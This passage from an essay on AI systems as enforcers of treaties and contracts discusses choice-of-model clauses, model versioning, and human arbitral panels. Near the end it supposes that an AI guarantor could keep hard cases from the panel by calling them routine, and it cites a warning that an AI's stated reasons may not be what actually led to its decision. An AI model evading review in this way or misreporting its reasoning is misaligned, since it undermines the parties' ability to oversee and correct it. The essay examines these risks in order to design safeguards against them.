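Consent would make the guarantor's judgment legitimate, but the judgment would still be substantive. A and B would also need to know which model's judgment they were accepting. Agreeing only to "an AI's discretion" would settle very little, because the same instruction can move two models in opposite directions. In Rizner's experiment, telling a model to act as the client's lawyer made Claude Opus 4.1 recommend breach 24.4 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often.

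Arbel and Hoffman suggest a "choice of model" clause, which would name the model, its version and the instructions it receives. The parties could then test the model on their draft before signing, much as a guarantor could show them in advance how it would decide likely cases. But a party may dislike an answer and keep quiet to save the deal, so signing after such a test is weaker evidence of consent than it seems.

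The clause also has to address later versions of the model. Arbel and Hoffman think a model's name without a version number should include its successors, as references to technical standards often do. This is sensible for a three-year contract, but under a fifty-year treaty, A and B could end up with an enforcer whose views neither has ever seen. Freezing the version avoids that but eventually leaves them with a very old model.

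In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen criticise the claim that language models can make judging more objective. Their criticism seems right when a judge picks the model after the dispute has begun, since the choice of model can determine the answer. It is weaker when the parties picked the model together before either knew which answer would help it.

### Human panels

The third reply is to let the AI find facts and carry out orders, and leave the rest to people. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses treaties with their own arbitral bodies and special rules of interpretation. Such a body could decide whether a burden is disproportionate, and the guarantor would then open the gates or collect the money.

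Posner wants people to decide close cases. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he warned that the reasons an AI gives may not be what led to its decision. If a case could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A government that has to explain a loss to its voters might well want a human to decide too.

But people are not obviously better at the task. The two tribunals that judged Argentina's crisis reached opposite conclusions. Human discretion may also be cruder than it looks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes findings that simple decision trees, using only a few facts about each case, can accurately model judges' bail decisions. The main advantage of a panel is that states can choose, question and replace its members.

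A panel also takes time, and the guarantor has to do something while it waits. Suppose the panel needs 60 days to decide whether a drought excuses A. If the gates stay shut, B's crops die and B can only be compensated with money. If the gates open, A loses water it can't get back. Either way, the temporary arrangement settles much of the dispute. A and B could agree that the guarantor will release half the water until the panel rules, in which case A would lose about 75 and B about 50. They would have to write this into the treaty.

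Someone must also decide which cases go to the panel. If the guarantor does this, it can keep a hard case for itself by calling it routine. Letting either state send any case to the panel would be safer, although A could then use the panel to delay every payment. Charging interest on late payments and making the losing state pay the panel's costs would remove most of the benefit of delaying.
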